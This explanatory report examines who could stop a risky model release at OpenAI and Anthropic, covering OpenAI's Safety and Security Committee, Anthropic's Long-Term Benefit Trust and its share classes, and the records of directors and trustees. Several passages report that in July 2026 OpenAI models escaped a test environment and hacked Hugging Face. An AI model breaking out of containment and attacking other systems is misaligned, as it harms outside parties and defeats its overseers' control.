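The Foundation is not alone in being able to remove directors. Not For Private Gain explains that under the Group's charter, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the Group's shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%, according to OpenAI. If votes match those stakes, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would take about 90% of the other shareholders' votes, including Microsoft's. Those shareholders could not choose the replacement.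 Still, a director who angered investors by holding back a model would know that they had this option, and it would become easier to use if new share issues shrank the Foundation's stake.

### What the agreements require

On safety and security issues, the Group's directors must consider only the mission. The same rule covers decisions by the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The California Attorney General's memorandum does not define what counts as a safety and security issue. Releasing a model surely qualifies, but promising customers a product by a certain date might not, even though the promise would put pressure on the later decision about release. On other issues, directors have only the usual duty in a public benefit corporation to balance interests.

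The memorandum gives the committee oversight of safety practices in model development and deployment. A separate contract between the Foundation and the Group is supposed to give it an "effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety. The committee can also require "mitigation measures," up to halting a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds, so it does not have to accept management's view of how much risk is tolerable.

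The committee's power over unreleased models is less clear, because the memorandum does not mention stopping a training run or a test. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The committee could not have prevented this if its power covered only releases.

The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not the Group's. The chair can attend all meetings of the Group's board and its committees, and must receive the information that the Group's directors regularly get, plus anything else they get about safety. These rights give the chair the same access to safety information as the Group's directors, but do not help if management withholds it from all of them.

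Another clause, which could help more, requires the Group to give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees without charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. Adams and Ferreira's model suggests that a strict board needs this kind of direct access, but part-time directors need staff to use it. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the Group.

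The memorandum sets no requirements for the committee's other members, so they need not have expertise in AI risk and may sit on the Group's board.

The two states describe the requirement for a second Foundation-only director differently. California's text gave the Foundation a year to have "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair serve only on its own board. The Delaware Department of Justice's summary required only that two Foundation directors, including the chair, stay off the Group's board. The Foundation met the Delaware version in September 2026 by appointing a new director, Paul Christiano. If "current" meant someone already on the board in October 2025, California's version required an existing director to leave the Group's board, which would have reduced the number of people on both boards. Christiano's appointment did not reduce that number. *OpenAI Report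 Card*, a one-year review by critics, nevertheless accepts that his appointment met the requirement.

A majority of the Group's directors must be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The Group's board decides whether a director meets the second condition. Unlike the New York Stock Exchange's rules, the memorandum sets no limit on payments between the company and a director's employer. Not For Private Gain argues that a majority of directors on the two boards have business ties or investments that could affect their judgment, although Altman is the only employee among them.

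The Group must also have a nominating committee made up only of independent directors, which excludes the chief executive. The Foundation holds the power to appoint directors, so the committee presumably suggests candidates. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not publicly confirmed that this committee existed or who was on it.

### Who could stop a doubtful release?

Suppose a new model would be very profitable and meets OpenAI's risk thresholds, but some directors doubt that it is safe. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal advisory group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker explains, although others could still stop the release.

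| Who could stop the release | Basis for the power | Who could replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Preparedness Framework | The Group's board |
| Safety and Security Committee | Paragraphs 9 and 11 of the California memorandum | Presumably the Foundation's board |
| The Group's board | General authority over the company; paragraph 8 of the memorandum allows it to consider only the mission | The Foundation's board, or two-thirds of shareholders within the yearly limit |
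| The Foundation's board | Paragraph 2, by replacing the Group's directors | The Foundation's board fills its own seats |

The committee has the most direct power, but the public does not know whether each release needs its advance approval or whether it can only object. If its approval is required, the committee can refuse until management provides the full test results, but if it can only object, it first has to learn that something is wrong.

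Committee members could also lose their places. By autumn 2026, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the Group's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. If the Foundation's board acts by majority vote, as boards normally do, any six of those nine could probably replace the committee's chair. The new chair would have to be a director who was not on the Group's board. OpenAI must warn California before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not require a warning before a change of members. OpenAI must also notify Delaware of "significant changes in corporate governance," which might include a new chair.

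Directors who replaced the chair to protect profits would breach their duty to the mission, so they could not do so openly. But they could say they had lost confidence in the chair's judgment, and that might be hard to disprove in court. Unlike Facebook's settlement, the memorandum does not protect members with a supermajority rule.

The chief executive apparently does have such protection. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require the votes of two-thirds of the Group's non-employee directors to dismiss him, according to court papers by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as Elon Musk's expert witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) reports that a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was previously enough.

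The Foundation may have a way around this rule. Suppose the Group's board consists of Altman and the eight other directors who sit on both boards. Dismissing him would then take six of those eight votes. If only four wanted to dismiss him, they would fail. But if the two Foundation-only directors agreed with them, the six would have a majority of the Foundation's 11 votes. They could then replace the reluctant members of the Group's board with people willing to dismiss him. They could also appoint directors who would stop a release. The two Foundation-only directors can therefore, with allies, influence the Group's decisions even though they have no vote there.

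### Overlapping boards

OpenAI says it puts most Foundation directors on both boards to "avoid fragmented governance" and to make the mission and commercial success advance together. This arrangement has some merit, because a director who takes part in the Group's decisions learns about its products, budgets and plans. A fully separate Foundation board would have to get that information from the company it was overseeing.

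Critics reply that people cannot easily oversee themselves. Not For Private Gain argues that if directors on both boards were loyal mainly to the business, the Foundation's power to appoint and remove them would mean little, and would mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the agreements were stronger than OpenAI's earlier proposals, but that directors on both boards would find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

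Directors who sit on both boards face no conflict between their legal duties on a release decision, because both boards must put the mission first. They do face one on matters such as fundraising and lobbying, where the Group's directors may weigh profits but the Foundation's directors owe their loyalty to the mission. They must have annual training on these duties from the Group's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

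More Foundation-only directors would not remove every financial incentive, because the Foundation gains when the Group does well. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed. It also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this financial interest could bias the committee towards speed. Foundation directors would not receive the money personally, but they might persuade themselves that a profitable release would pay for a lot of good work.

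Other critics doubt that the legal structure matters much. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three ultimately resolve conflicts in favor of financial interest. The committee's chair has since testified that the committee twice formally requested delays to models, which counts against the strongest version of Weissman's claim.

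### Secret contracts and public enforcement

Several documents that determine the committee's power are not public: the board resolution of September 15, 2024, which the memorandum cites as the source of the committee's authority; the contract that is supposed to give the committee an approval right; and the agreement on staff and resources. OpenAI also has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the committee may stop a training run, or whether the Foundation's full board can overrule it.

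OpenAI must give the California Attorney General the approval contract and any material amendments to it. Members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior staff of the Group must be available every quarter. The state can also hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review certain major transactions.

This oversight is the best reason to think the agreements are more than empty promises. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without California's written consent, and a San Francisco court can settle disputes about it. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who for the Foundation are "all of humanity." Public officials can therefore go to court if Foundation directors neglect the mission, a protection the public does not have with an ordinary public benefit corporation.

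But those officials have to find out about a problem and be willing to sue a large employer in the state. Court cases are also slow, and a judge cannot undo the harm from a dangerous model. The memorandum binds only the state and OpenAI, so a member of the public who believed the company had broken it would probably have to persuade the attorney general to act.

On November 16, 2026, California sued both the Foundation and the Group over the Hugging Face attack. The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The case relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which also apply to companies without a safety committee, so it may reveal little about how a court would interpret the committee's powers.

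The lawsuit also casts doubt on how much the state can learn from OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company answered subpoenas with mostly public information and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI had agreed in the memorandum to provide "timely information about its operations." A spokesperson told Boone that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

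### The annual report and a share listing

The Group must publish a report at least once a year showing its progress toward the mission. It had not published one when Not For Private Gain reviewed its compliance in early September 2026, before the first anniversary of the restructuring on October 28. It is unclear whether it has published one since. Not For Private Gain wants the report to explain what OpenAI counts as a safety decision, when the committee has used its powers, what staff the committee has and how the board judges independence. But the memorandum requires none of these details, so a report about useful products and charitable grants might be enough to comply.

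OpenAI may also sell shares to the public. It filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, since the Class N stock would still carry the right to appoint directors. The Foundation's board could choose to give up that stock, but it would have to give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or a material cut in the Class N shares' rights. The state could use that time to go to court, but it would have no veto.

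Because the Foundation appoints every director, OpenAI Group would probably count as a controlled company after a listing. But the memorandum would still require a majority of independent directors and an independent nominating committee. Under Delaware's 2025 amendment, a listing might give the board's findings on independence more legal weight.

A listing would also let more investors sue. While the Group is unlisted, investors need 2% of its shares, worth about $10 billion at the October 2025 valuation, to challenge how its directors balance interests. After a listing, $2 million worth would be enough. An investor who cared about the mission could sue as easily as one who wanted higher profits, but either case would be hard to win.

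## Governing documents: Anthropic and founder-controlled companies

Anthropic went public before OpenAI, listing on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Its prospectus disclosed much more about its governance than the company had before. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the co-founders choose the other three. The Trust is more separate from management than the OpenAI Foundation is from OpenAI Group, but it has less direct power over safety decisions, and the founders and employees can together overrule it.

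### How trustees get and keep their places

The Trust has seats for five trustees. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a reading of the final prospectus, the existing trustees fill these seats by majority vote after giving advance notice to the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which the other trustees can renew without limit. When Anthropic announced a new trustee in January 2026, it said the existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company.

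Notice is weaker than approval, because the committee apparently can't reject a candidate. But it gives the company time to object, and trustees who want a good working relationship with Anthropic may listen. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on the committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption for controlled companies to seat her there. She therefore learns in advance who may join the Trust, which elects directors who oversee her. She can also help choose candidates for the board's other seats.

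Short renewable terms give trustees a reason to avoid antagonizing one another. A trustee who thought the Trust was too lenient could lose their seat within a year if the others disagreed. A single, longer term might better protect a lone critic, as a final term seemed to do for independent directors in China. It would also make it harder to remove a trustee who neglected the work.

Critics also object that Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, after a year-long search. By October 2026 only the chair remained from that group, according to the list of trustees in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). This turnover has reduced the founders' direct influence, but it may not have changed the trustees' general outlook as much, since each group chose its successors.

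### From one seat to four

Anthropic first wrote a version of the Trust, then called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the Trust, explains the 2023 terms. The Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three. The increases depended on time and on how much money the company raised, but the Trust was to elect a majority of the board within four years in any case.

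Anthropic said it delayed because it thought a young company often works best with simple governance and because it wanted a chance to correct an experimental design before the Trust had full power. The board later grew to seven seats, and the Trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026, Zinner reports. Anthropic therefore met its deadline more than a year early.

The Trust elects four of the seven directors, so it needs all four votes to outvote the rest of the board. In early October 2026, one of those four seats was empty. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tied vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest, according to loops. If the Trust's three directors had opposed a release and the other three had supported it, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could have decided the matter. A slow search for a new director therefore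 favours management, even if nobody intends it to.

Zinner also notes that one of the Trust's four seats requires additional approval. Whoever gives that approval could block the Trust's preferred candidate, and without that seat the Trust has only three votes.

### What each class of shares can decide

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, three of which carry votes but no claim on the company's profits. The table follows the outline in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of the prospectus.

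| Class | Main holders | What the votes decide |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Who fills the four Class T seats, and whether to remove those directors |
| F (one share) | The Founder LLC, the co-founders' joint company | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other three board seats |
| A | Public investors and the founders | The remaining 49.9% of votes on general matters |
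| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

The Class F share lets the founders win any general vote on which they agree. Lichtenberg reports that they own about 240 million Class A shares each. Together that is roughly a tenth of the company, far less than their 50.1% of the votes. That percentage would not fall if the company sold more Class A shares or if the founders gave away most of their own, as they have pledged to do.

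No single founder controls the share. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, and the public investors effectively decide. While all seven founders remain, Dario and Daniela Amodei need the support of at least two of the other five to decide how the share is voted. This is a real limit on Dario, the chief executive, although most of the founders have worked with him for years.

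Outside investors also lost their own board seat in the listing. Anthropic had created the seat in 2023 to represent their views directly, and holders of preferred stock still filled it just before the listing. The general vote now fills all three seats that the Trust does not, so the founders decide who holds them. For these seats, the chief executive has to bargain only with his co-founders, whereas in Hermalin and Weisbach's model the chief executive bargains with the board.

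The Class F share disappears once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Class A holders would then elect the three directors, while the Trust would keep its own share, which has no expiry date. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust will run Anthropic from that point. KSL reports that the board would also then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Companies have used such terms to slow hostile takeovers, and Anthropic has long worried about the wrong people gaining control of AI.

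However, staggered terms could weaken the Trust. Delaware law usually requires cause to remove directors who serve staggered terms. If that rule applied to Class T directors, the Trust could no longer dismiss one simply for being too lenient about safety, and would have to wait up to three years for the term to end.

It is less clear when the exemption for controlled companies would end. The founders' 50.1% qualifies Anthropic for it, but KSL attributes Anthropic's controlled-company status to the Trust's power over the board. If the Trust's seats are enough to qualify the company on their own, an executive could stay on the nominating committee long after the founders have gone.

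### How the Trust could stop a release

Trustees have no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can advise the company but must otherwise act through the Class T directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that it expected the trustees to deal with extreme events and long-range issues. For example, it suggested the Trust could make sure the company's leaders had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first.

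The Trust gets advance notice of some major steps. According to loops, the charter in force before the listing covered transfers of a sufficiently capable model and of a majority of the company's shares. Neither category includes ordinary product launches, so trustees would probably have to hear about a worrying release from directors, staff or company briefings.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the Trust can block important decisions, but the published charter provisions that loops describes require only notice. Both accounts can be true if the Trust blocks decisions through its directors, which takes longer than blocking them directly and can fail at several points.

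Suppose management wants to release a profitable model and the trustees think it is too dangerous. The trustees would first try to persuade the four Class T directors, who could outvote the other three if they all agreed. If one of the four sided with management, the release would go ahead by four votes to three. The trustees could then replace that director, but this would take a majority of the trustees and a candidate ready to serve at short notice. Management might have released the model by then, and the new director would still have no duty to put safety first.

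Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL reports that its members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Both hold seats that the Trust fills, so neither depends on the founders for reappointment. But they are only two of seven directors, so the committee can stop a release only if the board has given it that power or if at least two of the other five directors support it. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a release directly.

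Anthropic's arrangement has one clear advantage over OpenAI's, which is that its trustees do not have to judge decisions they helped make. None of the trustees serving in October 2026 was also an Anthropic director, whereas most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business. But this separation also means that Anthropic's trustees know less about the company, and they oversee it part-time while holding main jobs elsewhere. In Adams and Ferreira's terms, they are independent but rely heavily on others for information.

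### Who can change or end the Trust

In 2023 there were three ways to change the Trust. The trustees could agree on a change with Anthropic's board or with the other stockholders. Under a "failsafe", a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could also make changes without the trustees' consent. Anthropic explained that the required supermajority would increase as the Trust gained seats, because the stakes would be higher and the company would have less need to experiment.

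Anthropic did not publish the voting thresholds for the failsafe that lets stockholders overrule the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical forum post from 2024, objected that stockholders might be able to overrule the Trust easily and that outsiders could not check. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* puts the threshold before November 2025 at 75% of the voting power, excluding the Trust's own shares and non-voting preferred stock. It also lists an alternative route that involved majorities of the founders' and preferred shares. The wiki relies on automated checks, so these details are tentative, but they suggest that the founders mattered to the failsafe from early on.

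According to loops, by early October 2026 the charter did not let other shareholders overrule the Trust. They could convert the Trust's share into ordinary stock only with its consent and supermajorities of several other share classes. Any remaining failsafe, loops infers, had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. A separate voting agreement, also secret, might have bound the Trust to choose directors in certain ways.

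The terms changed again with the listing. Mowshowitz concludes from the October prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. This fits an earlier report in Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) that a special class of employee stock would break ties on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz's summary does not specify how large a majority of employees the founders need. They could probably get their way in most disputes if they needed half of the employees, but not if they needed nine in ten.

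The main change since 2023 is in who can overrule the Trust. The failsafe was then partly for investors, and the lawyers who designed the Trust described the failsafe as safeguarding stockholders' interests. Outside investors now seem to matter much less, which makes a takeover by people who care only about profit less likely. But the people who can overrule the Trust are now the company's leaders and those who work for them. The Trust's independence is therefore weakest in a dispute with the founders, where a safety-focused body most needs it.

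Employees may still be a check on the founders. They include the safety researchers who would see a dangerous test result first, and they could refuse to support the founders. But most own shares, and all depend on management for their jobs. A secret ballot would make it easier for them to vote against the founders.

The Trust is also harder for the public to hold to account than OpenAI's nonprofit. It is a "purpose trust," which serves a purpose instead of named beneficiaries who could sue. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the Trust's lawyers, who wrote that the company and certain groups of long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust agreement. People with money at stake could therefore sue trustees who put too much weight on safety, but members of the public would have no obvious way to sue trustees who put too little weight on it. At OpenAI, Delaware's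 attorney general can go to court on behalf of the Foundation's beneficiaries.

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone who doesn't share its mission acquires the Class T share. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. But those provisions would be a poor substitute for a Trust that wanted caution, because they leave directors so much freedom.

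### Does founder control protect safety?

Anthropic justified the structure in 2023 by arguing that customers and suppliers can bargain for better terms, but members of the public can't charge the company for the risks it imposes on them. Because only stockholders can hold directors to account, Anthropic created the Trust as "a different kind of stockholder."

The founders' share extends this protection to the rest of the board. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that the aim was to insulate the company's leaders from outside shareholder pressure, and that the leaders had never had extra votes. In their letter to investors, the founders reserve the right to move more slowly for safety, even if this puts the company at a competitive disadvantage. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the letter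 gives the example of a model that Anthropic held back from wide release because of its hacking abilities.

Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic's stock, by Zinner's figures, but have no vote on general matters. This substantially insulates the Trust from shareholder votes, so the worry that a few large investors could together undo it is weaker than it was in 2024.

Anthropic can still come under financial pressure in other ways. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports, from documents filed with the prospectus, that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Suppliers also have a say in when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent, according to Zinner, who stresses that this is not evidence that they have used these rights to influence the company. Anthropic has also committed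 to spend about $900 billion, nearly all on computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026. It kept about $117 billion from the share sale, so it is not short of cash, but a delay for safety reasons would postpone revenue it needs to pay later bills.

Critics worry more about the people the structure protects. Vonk observes that seven founders and at most five trustees now decide what happens to a system that millions of people use, and that only governments are left to oversee them. Secrecy makes this worse. Four days before the prospectus came out, the article in Bilanz called the Trust opaque because Anthropic had not disclosed the Trust's terms, though it was already courting investors.

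Founder control helps safety only while the founders are more cautious than investors would be. They may well be, given what they have written about the risks of AI, and a founder whom other shareholders can't outvote can miss a sales target without being replaced. However, the founders are also large shareholders running a company that is competing with rivals. If they became careless, the public would depend on the Trust to restrain them, and the founders would already hold some of the votes needed to overrule it.

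### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Founder control is common. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to data that Lichtenberg cites. Anthropic is unusual because a body without a financial stake elects most of its board.

Alphabet, Google's parent, has no such body. Its shareholders elect all the directors, and the co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes, mostly through shares with ten votes each. Neither can decide an election alone, but Mark Zuckerberg can at Meta, where he holds a majority of the votes. Elon Musk has similar power at SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company, xAI. Bebchuk and Hamdani's criticism of independent directors at controlled companies applies to all three companies.

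None of the three companies has announced a board seat with a mandate to put AI safety first. The nearest equivalent is Meta's privacy committee, which has no general power over AI models. A director at any of these companies could still object to a dangerous release, and a founder who agreed could stop it without persuading anyone else. If the founder disagreed, the director's only appeal outside the company would be to a regulator or a court.

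In the table below, the powers to overrule are powers to vote, so they leave out lawsuits and regulation.

| Company and seats | Who appoints | Who can remove | Who can overrule the appointing body | Safety mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group, all directors | OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation; also two-thirds of shareholders, for up to a third of the board a year | Nobody; the Foundation's board fills its own seats | Directors must consider only the mission on safety matters; a Foundation committee can halt releases |
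| Anthropic, four Class T directors | Long-Term Benefit Trust | The Trust | Founders and employees together, according to Mowshowitz | Duty to balance safety with other interests; two sit on a safety and risk committee |
| Anthropic, other three directors | Founders, through the Class F share | Presumably the founders, by the same vote | Class A holders, but only if the founders are deadlocked | Duty to balance safety with other interests |
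| Alphabet, all directors | Shareholders, with Page and Brin holding a joint majority | The same shareholders | Nobody, if Page and Brin agree | None announced |
| Meta, all directors | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg holding a majority | The same shareholders; removal from the privacy committee needs a supermajority | Nobody | None for AI; a committee oversees privacy |
| SpaceX, all directors | Shareholders, with Musk holding a majority | Presumably the same shareholders | Nobody | None announced |

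## Appointment records: where safety directors came from and where they went

Many early oversight seats at OpenAI and Anthropic went to people from the same circle of AI safety researchers and funders as the labs' founders. Most of their successors are company executives, former officials or eminent academics. The newer directors have fewer personal ties to the founders, but more of them do business with the labs. Two people left oversight roles to become executives of the companies they had overseen.

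Neither lab routinely discloses who first suggested a candidate, so outsiders usually have to infer from a director's career how they came to join the board.

### OpenAI's outside directors

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it had three outside directors: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Three others had left earlier that year. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, left to avoid conflicts with his investments in AI companies. Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink, left at about the same time. Will Hurd, a former CIA officer and congressman, left to run for president.

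The table lists everyone from outside the company who has served on the nonprofit's board since November 2023. The information on current directors' business ties comes from Not For Private Gain.

| Director | On the board | Background | Ties to OpenAI or its market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | Since 2018 | Chief executive of Quora | Quora's chatbot platform, Poe, is a major OpenAI customer |
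| Tasha McCauley | 2018 to November 2023 | Technology executive; trustee of an effective altruism charity | None known |
| Helen Toner | September 2021 to November 2023 | AI policy researcher at Georgetown University | Had worked for Open Philanthropy, an early OpenAI funder |
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Since November 2023 | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
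| Larry Summers | November 2023 to November 2025 | Former US Treasury secretary | None known |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Since March 2024 | Doctor; former head of the Gates Foundation | None listed |
| Nicole Seligman | Since March 2024 | Former general counsel of Sony | None listed |
| Fidji Simo | March 2024 to 2025 | Chief executive of Instacart | Became an OpenAI executive |
| Paul Nakasone | Since June 2024 | Retired general; former head of the National Security Agency | None listed |
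| Zico Kolter | Since August 2024 | Machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University | None listed |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Since January 2025 | Head of Global Infrastructure Partners | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-center fund |
| David Vélez | Since July 2026 | Founder and chief executive of Nubank | Nubank is a customer |
| Robin Vince | Since July 2026 | Chief executive of BNY | BNY is a customer |
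| Paul Christiano | Since September 2026 | Alignment researcher and government adviser | Worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 |

Toner and McCauley left as part of the agreement that brought Altman back. Summers resigned after a congressional committee released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

### Anthropic's Class T directors and trustees

People with no reason for leaving in the table were still serving at the end of October 2026.

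| Person | Role and dates | Background | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Class T director, May 2024 to May 2026 | Co-founder of the data company Confluent | Possibly a conflict of interest |
| Reed Hastings | Class T director since May 2025 | Co-founder of Netflix | |
| Chris Liddell | Class T director since February 2026 | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; White House official under Trump | |
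| Vas Narasimhan | Class T director since the first half of 2026 | Doctor; chief executive of Novartis | |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Trustee since 2023 | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | |
| Jason Matheny | Trustee, 2023 | Head of the research institute RAND | To avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | Trustee, 2023 to April 2024 | Alignment researcher | Joined the US AI Safety Institute |
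| Kanika Bahl | Trustee, 2023 to January 2026 | Head of the charity Evidence Action | End of term |
| Zach Robinson | Trustee, 2023 to January 2026 | Head of effective altruism organisations | End of term |
| Richard Fontaine | Trustee since June 2025 | Head of the Center for a New American Security | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Trustee, January to August 2026 | Former California Supreme Court justice | Became an Anthropic executive |
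| Ben Bernanke | Trustee since July 2026 | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Trustee since October 2026 | Harvard astrophysicist | |

Based on these dates, the Trust has not had its full five trustees since Matheny left in December 2023. It had only three each time it appointed a Class T director, so two trustees could have decided each appointment.

### Friends and funders

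In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years. Open Philanthropy was a funder close to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to do more good than the money, because it hoped to influence how OpenAI approached safety.

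Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that Karnofsky lived with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who later worked at OpenAI. Today's stock exchange rules would not have automatically disqualified him as an independent director, because they cover people who live with a company's executives, and neither researcher was an executive yet. A judge applying the standard Strine used in the Oracle case might well have doubted that Karnofsky could investigate his housemates impartially.

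The arrangement put someone who took AI risk seriously on the board of a young lab. But the funder lost its leverage after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, because OpenAI no longer depended much on charitable grants. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after the Amodeis left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Toner, who had worked for him at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that September. Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, went to work at Anthropic in 2025.

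Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had links to Anthropic's governance as well. Luke Muehlhauser, a member of its staff, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. All five of the first trustees had led organisations that received grants from Open Philanthropy or on the recommendation of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Open Philanthropy grew out of. The trustees met the formal rule because they had no financial stake in Anthropic, but a donor who mattered to their organisations did.

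This tie might have made the trustees more lenient with Anthropic's founders, whom many people in the movement knew and trusted. It might also have made them stricter, since Open Philanthropy saw AI as a potential catastrophe and was unlikely to object if a trustee pressed for caution. Customers and suppliers have no comparable reason to welcome a delay.

OpenAI filled other seats partly through personal acquaintance. D'Angelo's company, Quora, went through the start-up programme Y Combinator in 2014, when Altman ran it. D'Angelo still voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, so directors with old business connections to the chief executive are not always loyal to him.

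### Compromise picks and former officials

Taylor and Summers joined OpenAI's board in November 2023 because both Altman and the directors who had dismissed him would accept them. For more than three months, they and D'Angelo were the entire board. Altman rejoined in March 2024 at the same time as Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo joined, so he had no vote on their appointments.

A compromise candidate owes the seat to both sides and so should find it easier to decide against either one, but this advantage fades once one side has left. By 2024 Altman was working with the new directors every month, while Toner and McCauley had no role in the company.

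Both labs have also recruited from national security. Nakasone joined OpenAI's board about four months after he retired from government. His experience with cyberattacks became more relevant in July 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence.

Fontaine worked at the National Security Council and the State Department before he ran a think tank. In its announcement, Anthropic quoted him as saying that conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei and the Trust's staff had convinced him the company took the dangers of AI seriously. It is normal for a recruit to talk with executives before joining the body that helps oversee them, but this also gives the founders a chance to influence whom the trustees choose. Dario Amodei stressed in the same announcement that democracies should keep their lead in responsible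 AI development. A trustee who shares that priority may think that delaying a model can also harm security.

Liddell was deputy White House chief of staff during Trump's first term. Longterm Wiki dates his appointment to February 2026, the month Trump ordered an end to the government's contracts with Anthropic. A director who knew the administration may have been useful to the company then. In Anthropic's announcement, Daniela Amodei more broadly cited his record in technology, public service and governance.

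### Customers and suppliers on OpenAI's boards

According to Not For Private Gain, six of the Foundation's ten directors in early September 2026 had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Five are outside directors: D'Angelo, Taylor, Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince. The sixth is Altman, who has invested in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including the fusion company Helion.

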